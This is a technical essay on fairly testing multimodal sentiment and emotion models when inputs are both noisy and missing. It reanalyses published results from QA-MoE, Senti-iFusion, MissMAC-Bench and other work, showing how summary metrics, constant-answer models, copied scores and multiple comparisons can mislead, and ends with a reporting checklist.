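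Training on degraded inputs can raise accuracy in cells with noisy or missing inputs whatever the model's design, so a new model trained this way can't be fairly compared with a rival that wasn't. Zhu and colleagues therefore train QA-MoE and two rivals both with and without degraded inputs. The rivals are MMA, a sentiment model built for complete inputs, and SAM-LML, the model of Mai, Han and Hu. All three models are tested on the mixed set, which contains random combinations of noise and missing inputs.

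| Model and training | 7-class accuracy | 2-class accuracy | F1 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, clean | 46.9 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 0.693 |
| MMA, degraded | 51.8 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 0.688 |
| SAM-LML, clean | 49.4 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 0.628 |
| SAM-LML, degraded | 52.5 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 0.599 |
| QA-MoE, clean | 53.6 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 0.589 |
| QA-MoE, degraded | 54.5 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 0.515 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that QA-MoE trained on clean data has higher 7-class accuracy than SAM-LML trained with degradation (53.6% against 52.5%). They conclude that QA-MoE's robustness comes mainly from its design. This is a good form of argument, because SAM-LML has the advantage in training and still scores lower. But 1.1 points is seven or eight clips out of 686, and all the experiments use one random seed.

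When both models get the same training, the comparison depends on the metric. QA-MoE beats SAM-LML by 4.2 points in 7-class accuracy when both train on clean data, and by 2.0 points when both train on degraded data. With degraded training data, SAM-LML is ahead by 1.7 points in 2-class accuracy and also leads on F1. The paper's ablation results give a 2-class accuracy of 88.8% instead of 87.9% for what seems to be the same version of QA-MoE, which would halve the 2-class gap. Neither model is clearly better at telling positive from negative, and neither the 2.0-point nor the 1.7-point difference is large for a test set of this size.

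The clean-trained MMA row matches, on all four metrics, the results that the paper lists for MMA on clean, complete clips, which Zhu and colleagues took from an earlier publication. QA-MoE's clean-trained row repeats two of its clean-test figures, the 53.6% and the F1 of 87.6. Zhu and colleagues don't explain these matches in the main text or the appendix. A model trained on clean data should normally lose accuracy on damaged clips, so these rows need an explanation before anyone uses the table to compare robustness.

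Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether the SAM-LML checkpoint in their heat maps was trained on degraded inputs. If it was trained only on clean inputs, QA-MoE's 9-point lead at the starred cell combines the effects of design and training.

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* shows how much including plain retraining as a baseline can change a conclusion. The paper proposes editing one layer of a trained model to rotate the layer's main input directions towards those of a text-only model. In the main comparison without images, this edit beats three specialised methods on all three datasets. A separate cost analysis includes plain retraining, in which the model learns from each example with and without its image. The table gives F1 on SNLI-VE with the image missing.

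| Design | Unchanged | Edited | Retrained | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention fusion | 66.35 | 74.41 | 79.92 | 81.85 |
| CLIP with averaged features | 74.15 | 75.58 | 76.31 | 76.52 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.64 | 70.65 | 75.05 | 77.51 |

Retraining beats the edit for all three designs, by 5.5 points for the first. But the edit takes less computing time, even counting the text-only model it needs, and lowers the score on complete inputs by at most 1.0 point, compared with 0.5 to 1.4 points for retraining. So the evidence supports the edit as a low-compute repair for an existing model, but not as the most accurate way to prepare for missing images.

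Both models need to be trained on the same kinds of damage, as well as the same amount. If both train on the noise used in the test, the comparison is fair but gives little evidence of how they handle unfamiliar damage. Palo and colleagues kept their test corruptions out of training for this reason.

### A model trained for one cell

A low score in a harsh cell may mean that the model is poor or that too little information is left for any model to do well. Training a specialist on exactly that combination of noise and missing inputs helps to tell which. The text-only models above are such specialists, because they were trained and tested with the image always absent. Retraining brought the CLIP model within 0.2 points of its specialist, so there is little left to gain from retraining it. BLIP-2 remained 2.5 points below its specialist.

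However, a specialist's score is an estimate that another model can exceed. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate QA-MoE for each missing rate, without noise, and these models can be compared with the single checkpoint from their grid. The figures are 7-class accuracies on CMU-MOSI.

| Missing rate | Trained for that rate | Single checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| 30% | 47.2 | 49.3 |
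| 50% | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| 70% | 30.5 | 34.7 |

The single checkpoint is ahead at all seven rates, including the three not shown, possibly because a model trained only at a 70% missing rate rarely sees a complete clip and has less chance to learn how words, voice and face relate. The two tests may also have removed inputs by slightly different rules, and each score comes from one training run. Anyone who used the specialist's score as the upper limit at 70% would conclude that the single checkpoint had reached 114% of what is attainable.

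The attainable score in a cell is at least as high as any trained model's score there, so the best estimate is the highest score among all the candidates, including the specialist, the single-modality models and the simple fusion model. The tester should choose the top model on separate validation clips, because the highest of many scores on the test clips is partly luck.

Training a specialist for each of 64 cells with three seeds would take 192 runs. Five cells would usually be enough: the clean corner, the far end of each edge, the centre and the harshest corner. That takes 15 runs and shows roughly where the general model falls short.

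Speech recognition allows an easier estimate of the room for improvement. Kim and colleagues calculated the error rate of a perfect editor who knows the correct transcript but can use only words from the candidate lists. Averaged over the four kinds of noise, this editor would get 13.7% of the words wrong with Whisper's candidates alone and 4.5% with the lip reader's candidates added. DualHyp's error rate of 13.2% is slightly lower than the audio-only figure, so it must have recovered some words missing from the audio candidates, either from the damaged video or by the language model guessing from context. The gap between 13.2% and 4.5% is an optimistic estimate of how much DualHyp could improve, because no real system knows the correct transcript in advance.

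## Summarising a grid without overstating robustness

A full grid is awkward to report, even with good baselines. One model on an eight-by-eight grid has 64 accuracies, and a comparison of six models on two datasets has 768. Most readers want one number per model, and how a tester calculates it can affect which model ranks first.

### One grid, six summaries

The next table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two models, C and D. C is more accurate on clean inputs, but D loses less accuracy as the damage gets worse.

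| Noise | Nothing missing | 20% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C: 84, D: 76 | C: 78, D: 73 | C: 62, D: 66 |
| Moderate | C: 78, D: 73 | C: 70, D: 69 | C: 52, D: 60 |
| Strong | C: 64, D: 66 | C: 52, D: 60 | C: 38, D: 50 |

Six common summaries of these nine cells split four to two.

| Summary | C | D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the nine cells | 64.2 | 65.9 | D |
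| Mean weighted by expected conditions | 78.6 | 73.3 | C |
| Worst cell | 38 | 50 | D |
| Fall from the mildest cell to the harshest | 46 | 26 | D |
| Cells with at least 70% accuracy | 4 | 3 | C |
| Cells with at least 60% accuracy | 6 | 8 | D |

The plain mean gives strong noise with half the inputs missing the same weight as clean, complete input, as if the two were equally common. It also depends on how severe the tester made the harshest conditions. Without the strong-noise row, C would lead by 70.7 to 69.5.

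A weighted mean counts each cell in proportion to how often the tester expects its conditions. Here noise is absent 70% of the time, moderate 20% and strong 10%, the three missing rates have weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the two faults are independent. If the weights are uncertain, a break-even point is more useful than a single mean. C leads by 8 points in the mildest cell and D by 12 in the harshest, so for a device that is always in one of those two states, C is better on average if the harsh state takes up less than 40% of the time. If the faults share a common cause, such as heavy rain, the joint cells get more weight, which favours D.

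Accuracy in the worst cell matters most when one bad failure would do serious harm. However, because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates, it tends to fall below the true accuracy of even the worst cell, and by more as the number of cells grows. Like the plain mean, it also depends on how harsh the tester made the grid.

A slope, or a fall between two cells, measures how sensitive a model is to damaged inputs, regardless of its accuracy. Slopes are measured in points per step of λ or η, so they aren't comparable between papers that use different noise operators. A slope also flattens once a model is close to guessing, which can make a failed model look stable.

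The last option is to find the region where accuracy stays above a limit that the application requires. C has the larger region at a limit of 70%, but D does at 60%, so the tester has to justify the limit before looking at the results. Describing the region's boundary is better than giving its share of the grid, because adding harsh cells shrinks the share without moving the boundary.

Sampling error makes that boundary uncertain. In Zhu and colleagues' grid for QA-MoE, 8 of the 64 cells have a 7-class accuracy above 50%. With a standard error of about 1.9 points per cell, a cell needs an accuracy of at least 53.1% for a one-sided 95% interval to stay above 50%, and only four cells reach that level.

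### Two published pairs of measures

Researchers have twice proposed reporting a pair of numbers, one for a model's accuracy on damaged inputs and one for its decline in accuracy. In the 2021 MULTIBENCH test collection, Liang and colleagues defined relative robustness as accuracy on imperfect inputs, and effective robustness as the rate at which accuracy drops after equalising for accuracy on clean test data.

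The top row and left column of the invented grid are single-fault curves, which these measures were designed for. With nothing missing, C averages 71.0% over the two noise levels and D averages 69.5%, so C has better relative robustness. If the tester adjusts for clean accuracy by subtracting it, C loses 6 and 20 points at the two levels, while D loses 3 and 10, so D has better effective robustness.

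Subtraction favours weak models, because a model that starts at 55% on a two-way choice can lose only 5 points before it is guessing. A fairer method is to compare each model with others of the same clean accuracy. If ordinary models with 84% clean accuracy typically keep 60% under strong noise, and those with 76% keep 56%, then C is 4 points better than expected and D is 10 points better. This comparison needs results from many models, which few studies of joint faults have.

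*MissMAC-Bench* (2026) measures competence and resilience. Competence is the mean performance over all the missing-input scenarios in a protocol. Resilience is the standard deviation over the same scenarios, so a lower resilience score means a steadier model. Over the two incomplete cells in the top row of the invented grid, C has a competence of 70.0 and a resilience of 8.0, and D has 69.5 and 3.5.

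Competence is a model's average performance across the tested scenarios, with each scenario weighted equally. Resilience is higher when performance varies less between scenarios, even if performance is poor in all of them. A program that always gives the same answer has a standard deviation of zero and therefore gets a perfect resilience score.

One of the benchmark's own models seems to do this. DCCA, a method that trains the vectors of different modalities to correlate, was tested on MELD, a set of clips from the television series *Friends* with seven emotion labels. When paired with the largest language model tested, it has exactly the same accuracy (48.1%) and weighted F1 (31.3%) with complete inputs, with words only, with voice and face only, and in the harshest setting of both random protocols. If a model always gives the same answer, its weighted F1 is its accuracy p times the 2p/(1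 + p) given earlier. For p = 48.1% this is about 31%, so DCCA is almost certainly giving every clip the same label.

The benchmark's researchers note that MELD's uneven labels let models look stable by favouring frequent emotions, while results fluctuate more on the more balanced IEMOCAP dataset. Yet they conclude that classifying emotions is inherently more resilient to missing inputs than scoring sentiment. Part of that difference could come from the uneven labels, because a classifier that falls back on a common emotion keeps much of its accuracy.

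### Higher accuracy and a larger fall

The two kinds of measure can rank models in opposite orders on real results. Zhu and colleagues tested six models on CMU-MOSI, without noise, at missing rates from 10% to 70%. The table gives their 7-class accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Mean of seven rates | At 10% | At 70% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-MoE | 42.0 | 53.3 | 30.5 | 22.8 |
| SAM-LML | 35.9 | 45.6 | 26.4 | 19.2 |
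| MMIN | 34.5 | 41.2 | 28.4 | 12.8 |
| IMDer | 34.2 | 42.1 | 26.5 | 15.6 |
| MCTN | 33.6 | 39.8 | 27.5 | 12.3 |
| MoMKE | 28.5 | 35.1 | 22.4 | 12.7 |

QA-MoE is the most accurate model at every rate but also has the largest drop in accuracy. Ranking the models from smallest to largest drop almost exactly reverses their ranking by mean accuracy. A paper that reported only the drops could therefore present MoMKE as one of the most robust models, even though it is the least accurate at every rate.

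In Zhu and colleagues' table, QA-MoE falls by 22.8 points and SAM-LML by 19.2, though readers have to calculate QA-MoE's fall themselves. The text compares SAM-LML's fall with QA-MoE's mean accuracy of 42.0%, so a reader who sees only those two figures could easily assume that QA-MoE fell by less.

Whether the larger fall is a weakness depends on the scale. QA-MoE keeps 57.2% of the accuracy it had at 10% missing, nearly the same as SAM-LML's 57.9%. Counting only accuracy above the 14.3% expected from uniform guessing among seven classes, QA-MoE keeps 42% and SAM-LML 39%. Always guessing the most common label sets a higher floor. *Senti-iFusion* reports that 22.2% of the clips in this test set are "weak negative". If that category matches one of the seven classes, QA-MoE keeps 27% of its accuracy above this floor and SAM-LML keeps 18%.

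The F1 scores in the same table allow a fairer comparison because the two models start almost level, QA-MoE at 85.1 and SAM-LML at 84.7. QA-MoE falls by 16.4 points to 68.7, and SAM-LML falls by 19.1 to 65.6. Since QA-MoE declines less in F1, its larger fall in 7-class accuracy probably reflects its higher starting point there.

In this test, a separate model was trained for each missing rate, so none of these falls shows how much accuracy a single model loses. SAM-LML's accuracy rises slightly between 30% and 40% missing, from 37.5% to 37.8%, which could be variation between training runs. The frozen QA-MoE checkpoint behind the heat map falls by 19.5 points between 10% and 70% missing, but this isn't comparable with SAM-LML's 19.2-point fall, because SAM-LML was retrained for each rate.

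### Averages over different conditions

Means can be compared between models only if they cover the same cells. Zhu and colleagues also tested models on all seven fixed combinations of words, voice and face, six of them incomplete. In the final column of their results, which is an average, QA-MoE beats the next-best model by 2.74 points of 2-class accuracy on CMU-MOSI and 2.08 on CMU-MOSEI.

Recalculating the column from the individual results shows that QA-MoE's average includes the complete inputs and MoMKE's does not.

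| Dataset and model | Published average | Six incomplete conditions | All seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, QA-MoE | 77.98 | 75.98 | 77.98 |
| CMU-MOSI, MoMKE | 75.24 | 75.24 | 77.05 |
| CMU-MOSEI, QA-MoE | 81.41 | 80.16 | 81.41 |
| CMU-MOSEI, MoMKE | 79.33 | 79.33 | 80.44 |

Over the six incomplete conditions, QA-MoE leads by 0.74 points on CMU-MOSI and 0.83 on CMU-MOSEI. Over all seven, it leads by 0.92 and 0.97. QA-MoE still comes first, but about two thirds of its published lead on CMU-MOSI comes from the extra condition. The remaining lead is roughly five clips out of 686 per condition. MoMKE is ahead when only the face is available.

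Eight of the ten averages for rival models on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI cover six conditions. The other two, MMIN's on CMU-MOSI and IMDer's on CMU-MOSEI, are within 0.04 points of the seven-condition mean. On IEMOCAP, every model's average covers all seven conditions. The inconsistency could have come from copying averages from earlier papers that calculated them differently, and there is no reason to think it was deliberate. Recalculating every average from the same list of cells takes a few minutes and would have revealed the problem.

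Even the corrected average is a poor guide to accuracy in use. QA-MoE scores between 87% and 89% in the three incomplete conditions with words and between 62% and 66% in the three without, so its average of 76% is far from its accuracy in any of them. Weighting the six conditions equally also assumes that the words are missing half the time. If each modality has a 20% chance of being missing and the tester excludes empty clips, the subset formula gives 84.6% for QA-MoE and 83.0% for MoMKE on CMU-MOSI, assuming that each model's seven results come from one checkpoint. This lead of 1.6 points is about twice the lead in the six-condition average, mostly because QA-MoE does better on complete clips.

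The same results show that QA-MoE depends on text about as much as the five rival models do. On CMU-MOSI, its accuracy falls by 24.3 points when text is missing, compared with 22.1 to 25.0 points for the rivals. QA-MoE has the highest accuracy with voice and face alone. However, the results don't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that it is remarkably stable without text while the rivals degrade greatly, or their conclusion that it doesn't rely on a single modality.

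### High accuracy from a single answer

Besides Self-MM, which labelled most clips weakly negative, at least one other model in *Senti-iFusion* has a misleadingly high accuracy. In the paper's tests, the program removes whole modalities from a chosen share of clips and also blanks a random part of what is left, from 0% to 100%. The paper reports results only by the share of clips with missing modalities, so each published point is an average over the severity of the partial loss.

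Several of the rival models appear to give the same answer for every clip. When every CMU-MOSI clip lacks at least one modality, LNLN has a 2-class accuracy of 57.77% and an F1 of 42.31% with either the voice alone or the face alone. DMD has an accuracy of 42.23% and an F1 of 25.07% with the voice alone and with voice and face together, and Self-MM has the same scores with the face alone. The two accuracies add up to 100%, as the shares of positive and negative clips would. The constant-answer formula gives F1 scores of 42.31% and 25.07% for these accuracies, so all five results match those of a program that always gives the same label.

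With the face alone, LNLN has the highest accuracy of the six models at 57.77%, just ahead of Senti-iFusion, the paper's proposed model, at 57.62%. Ranking by accuracy would therefore put first a model that gives the same answer for every input. The F1 scores clearly separate the two, at 42.3% for LNLN and 57.4% for Senti-iFusion.

(The formula turns up another problem. CubeMLP's scores with the voice alone, 44.75% and 27.67%, also fit a constant answer, but for a label share of 307 clips in 686, where DMD's fit 277 in 656. The figures would agree if CubeMLP's row counted 30 neutral clips as positive and the other rows left them out. In that case the accuracies in one column don't all measure the same thing.)

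Counting wins is no safer than averaging. The paper credits Senti-iFusion with top results in four of the six combinations of available inputs, but no single metric gives four. The model ranks first in all six by mean absolute error, in three each by F1 and 5-class accuracy, and in two each by 7-class and 2-class accuracy. A win also counts the same whether the margin is large or tiny. When only the face is available, for example, the top two models have errors of 1.3837 and 1.3842.

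A tester can expose a model that gives the same answer to every input by counting its predicted labels or by reporting balanced accuracy. Such a model scores 50% balanced accuracy in a two-way choice, whichever answer it gives.

### Scores copied from other papers

Rerunning every competing model takes a lot of time and compute, so researchers often copy published scores. In their noise-only comparison, Zhu and colleagues run only QA-MoE and take the other models' results from Mai and colleagues. On CMU-MOSI, QA-MoE beats SAM-LML by an average of 0.6 points of 2-class accuracy across seven noise levels, and by 0.4 points, or about three clips, at λ = 0.7. A lead that small is meaningful only if both groups damaged the inputs in the same way. A slightly different reference standard deviation, or another set of random draws, could produce a half-point difference.

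Three models in both Zhu and colleagues' missing-rate comparison and *MissMAC-Bench* show how much the protocol can matter. Their results are 7-class accuracies on CMU-MOSI in the condition labelled 70% or 0.7 in each source.

| Model | Zhu and colleagues | *MissMAC-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| MMIN | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| IMDer | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| MoMKE | 22.4 | 26.0 |

MoMKE is last by 4.1 points in one column and first by 0.4 in the other. The first column's results come from training at the missing rate used in the test. The benchmark forbids this because its researchers argue that nobody knows that rate in advance, and it requires one set of trained weights for all conditions. The two columns also use different software to extract the voice and face features, so these results can't isolate the cause of the reversal.

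Published scores for the same model differ even when inputs are complete. MoMKE's F1 on complete CMU-MOSI clips is 87.9% in Zhu and colleagues' results and 80.3% in the benchmark's. This 7.6-point gap is several times QA-MoE's 1.1-point lead over MoMKE on the same metric. Scores copied from other papers still give a rough idea of performance, but researchers should mark them in tables and not use them to support claims about small differences.

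### Testing many cells

Searching a grid for cells where one model wins can turn up differences that are due to chance. If two models are equally good and a tester compares them in 64 cells at the 5% level, about three comparisons will be significant by chance on average. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 96%. Because the cells share clips, false results tend to cluster in neighbouring cells, which can look like a region where one model is really better.

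The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 64 cells, each p-value must be below 0.0008. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 15% of 686 clips, the standard error of their paired difference in accuracy is √(0.15/686), or 1.5 points. The smallest significant difference then rises from 2.9 points for one planned comparison to 5.0 points for 64.

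A permutation test loses less power because it takes the shared clips into account. It works on the stored results for each clip:

1. For each clip, the program swaps the two models' full sets of 64 results with a probability of one half.
2. It recalculates the difference in every cell and keeps the largest.
3. It repeats this several thousand times.
4. A real difference counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these largest differences.

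As with the bootstrap, the program should keep clips of the same speaker together.

It is better still to choose one summary in advance, such as the weighted mean, and test only that. The program calculates each clip's weighted score under both models and treats the differences as one paired sample. The mean of 64 cells is less precise than it looks, because every cell contains the same clips. If each cell has a standard error of 1.9 points and the correlation between cells is 0.5, the plain mean has a standard error of about 1.35 points. If the cells were independent, it would be 0.24 points.

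A count of winning cells has the same weakness. In the noise-only comparison with SAM-LML, QA-MoE scores higher in 13 of 14 cells across two datasets and ties in the other. These cells come from only two sets of clips, and the rival scores are copied, so the count is much weaker evidence than 14 independent tests would be. It adds little evidence beyond the size of the lead.

Paired tests on clips compare only one trained checkpoint per model, so a claim about a method also needs several training seeds. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, two methods with three seeds each must differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be significant. With ten seeds each, they must differ by about 0.9 points. Zhu and colleagues and *Senti-iFusion* each use one fixed seed. *MissMAC-Bench* averages over ten seeds but describes them as a way to cover enough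 missing patterns, so the seeds may change the masks and not the trained weights.

Comparing many methods causes a further selection effect. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training on pooled data. The models had to work in an environment absent from training, such as a new kitchen. Dong, Li and colleagues used the same data splits and hyperparameter search for each method and averaged results over three seeds, training 7,402 networks in total.

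They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training, but the gains vary more than that suggests. The best specialised method beats ordinary training by 1.0 point on sentiment, 5.1 on kitchen actions with video and sound, and 8.3 on faults in electric motors. However, each lead is for whichever of eight methods scored highest. If eight equally good methods each had a standard error of one point, the top scorer would appear about 1.4 points better than it is, which could explain the sentiment lead but not the other two.

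The best method also changes from task to task. MBCD leads on kitchen actions with video and sound, but it comes last on motor faults, 0.8 points below ordinary training, and scores 3.3 points below ordinary training on sentiment. Someone who had to choose a method before seeing the results couldn't count on getting any of the three leads. The same problem arises in a grid when different models win in different regions, because a summary of "the best model in each cell" then doesn't describe any single model that someone could install.

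### A reporting checklist

A paper that reports joint damage should give the following:

- the damage rule for each modality, the unit of λ, the definition of the missing rate, and whether empty clips count
- whether one frozen checkpoint produced all the cells, and which kinds of damage it met in training
- every cell or every subset accuracy, with the number of test clips
- the main summary, with its weights or limit, fixed before testing and justified by the intended use
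- the accuracy and the fall of every model, on the same metric
- a list of the cells behind each average, identical for all models
- the score of the best constant answer, and how often each model gives its most common label
- which rival scores are copied, and under what protocol the original authors obtained them
- the number of training seeds and mask draws, a paired interval for the main comparison, and the correction for any others
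- for a claim that faults make each other worse, the additive expectation and the scale used

The sentence "QA-MoE remains robust when noise and missing inputs occur together, at any intensity" would overstate the results in the published QA-MoE grid. The grid covers only levels and kinds of damage that were used in training. In its harshest cell, accuracy is less than 5 points above the 22% that a constant "weak negative" answer might get.

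The same 64 numbers do support this summary: "A QA-MoE checkpoint from a single training run, trained on the same kinds of damage, was tested on 686 CMU-MOSI clips. Its 7-class accuracy was 54.5% with clean, complete inputs, 44.6% at λ = 0.3 with 20% missing, and 26.9% at λ = 0.7 with 70% missing."
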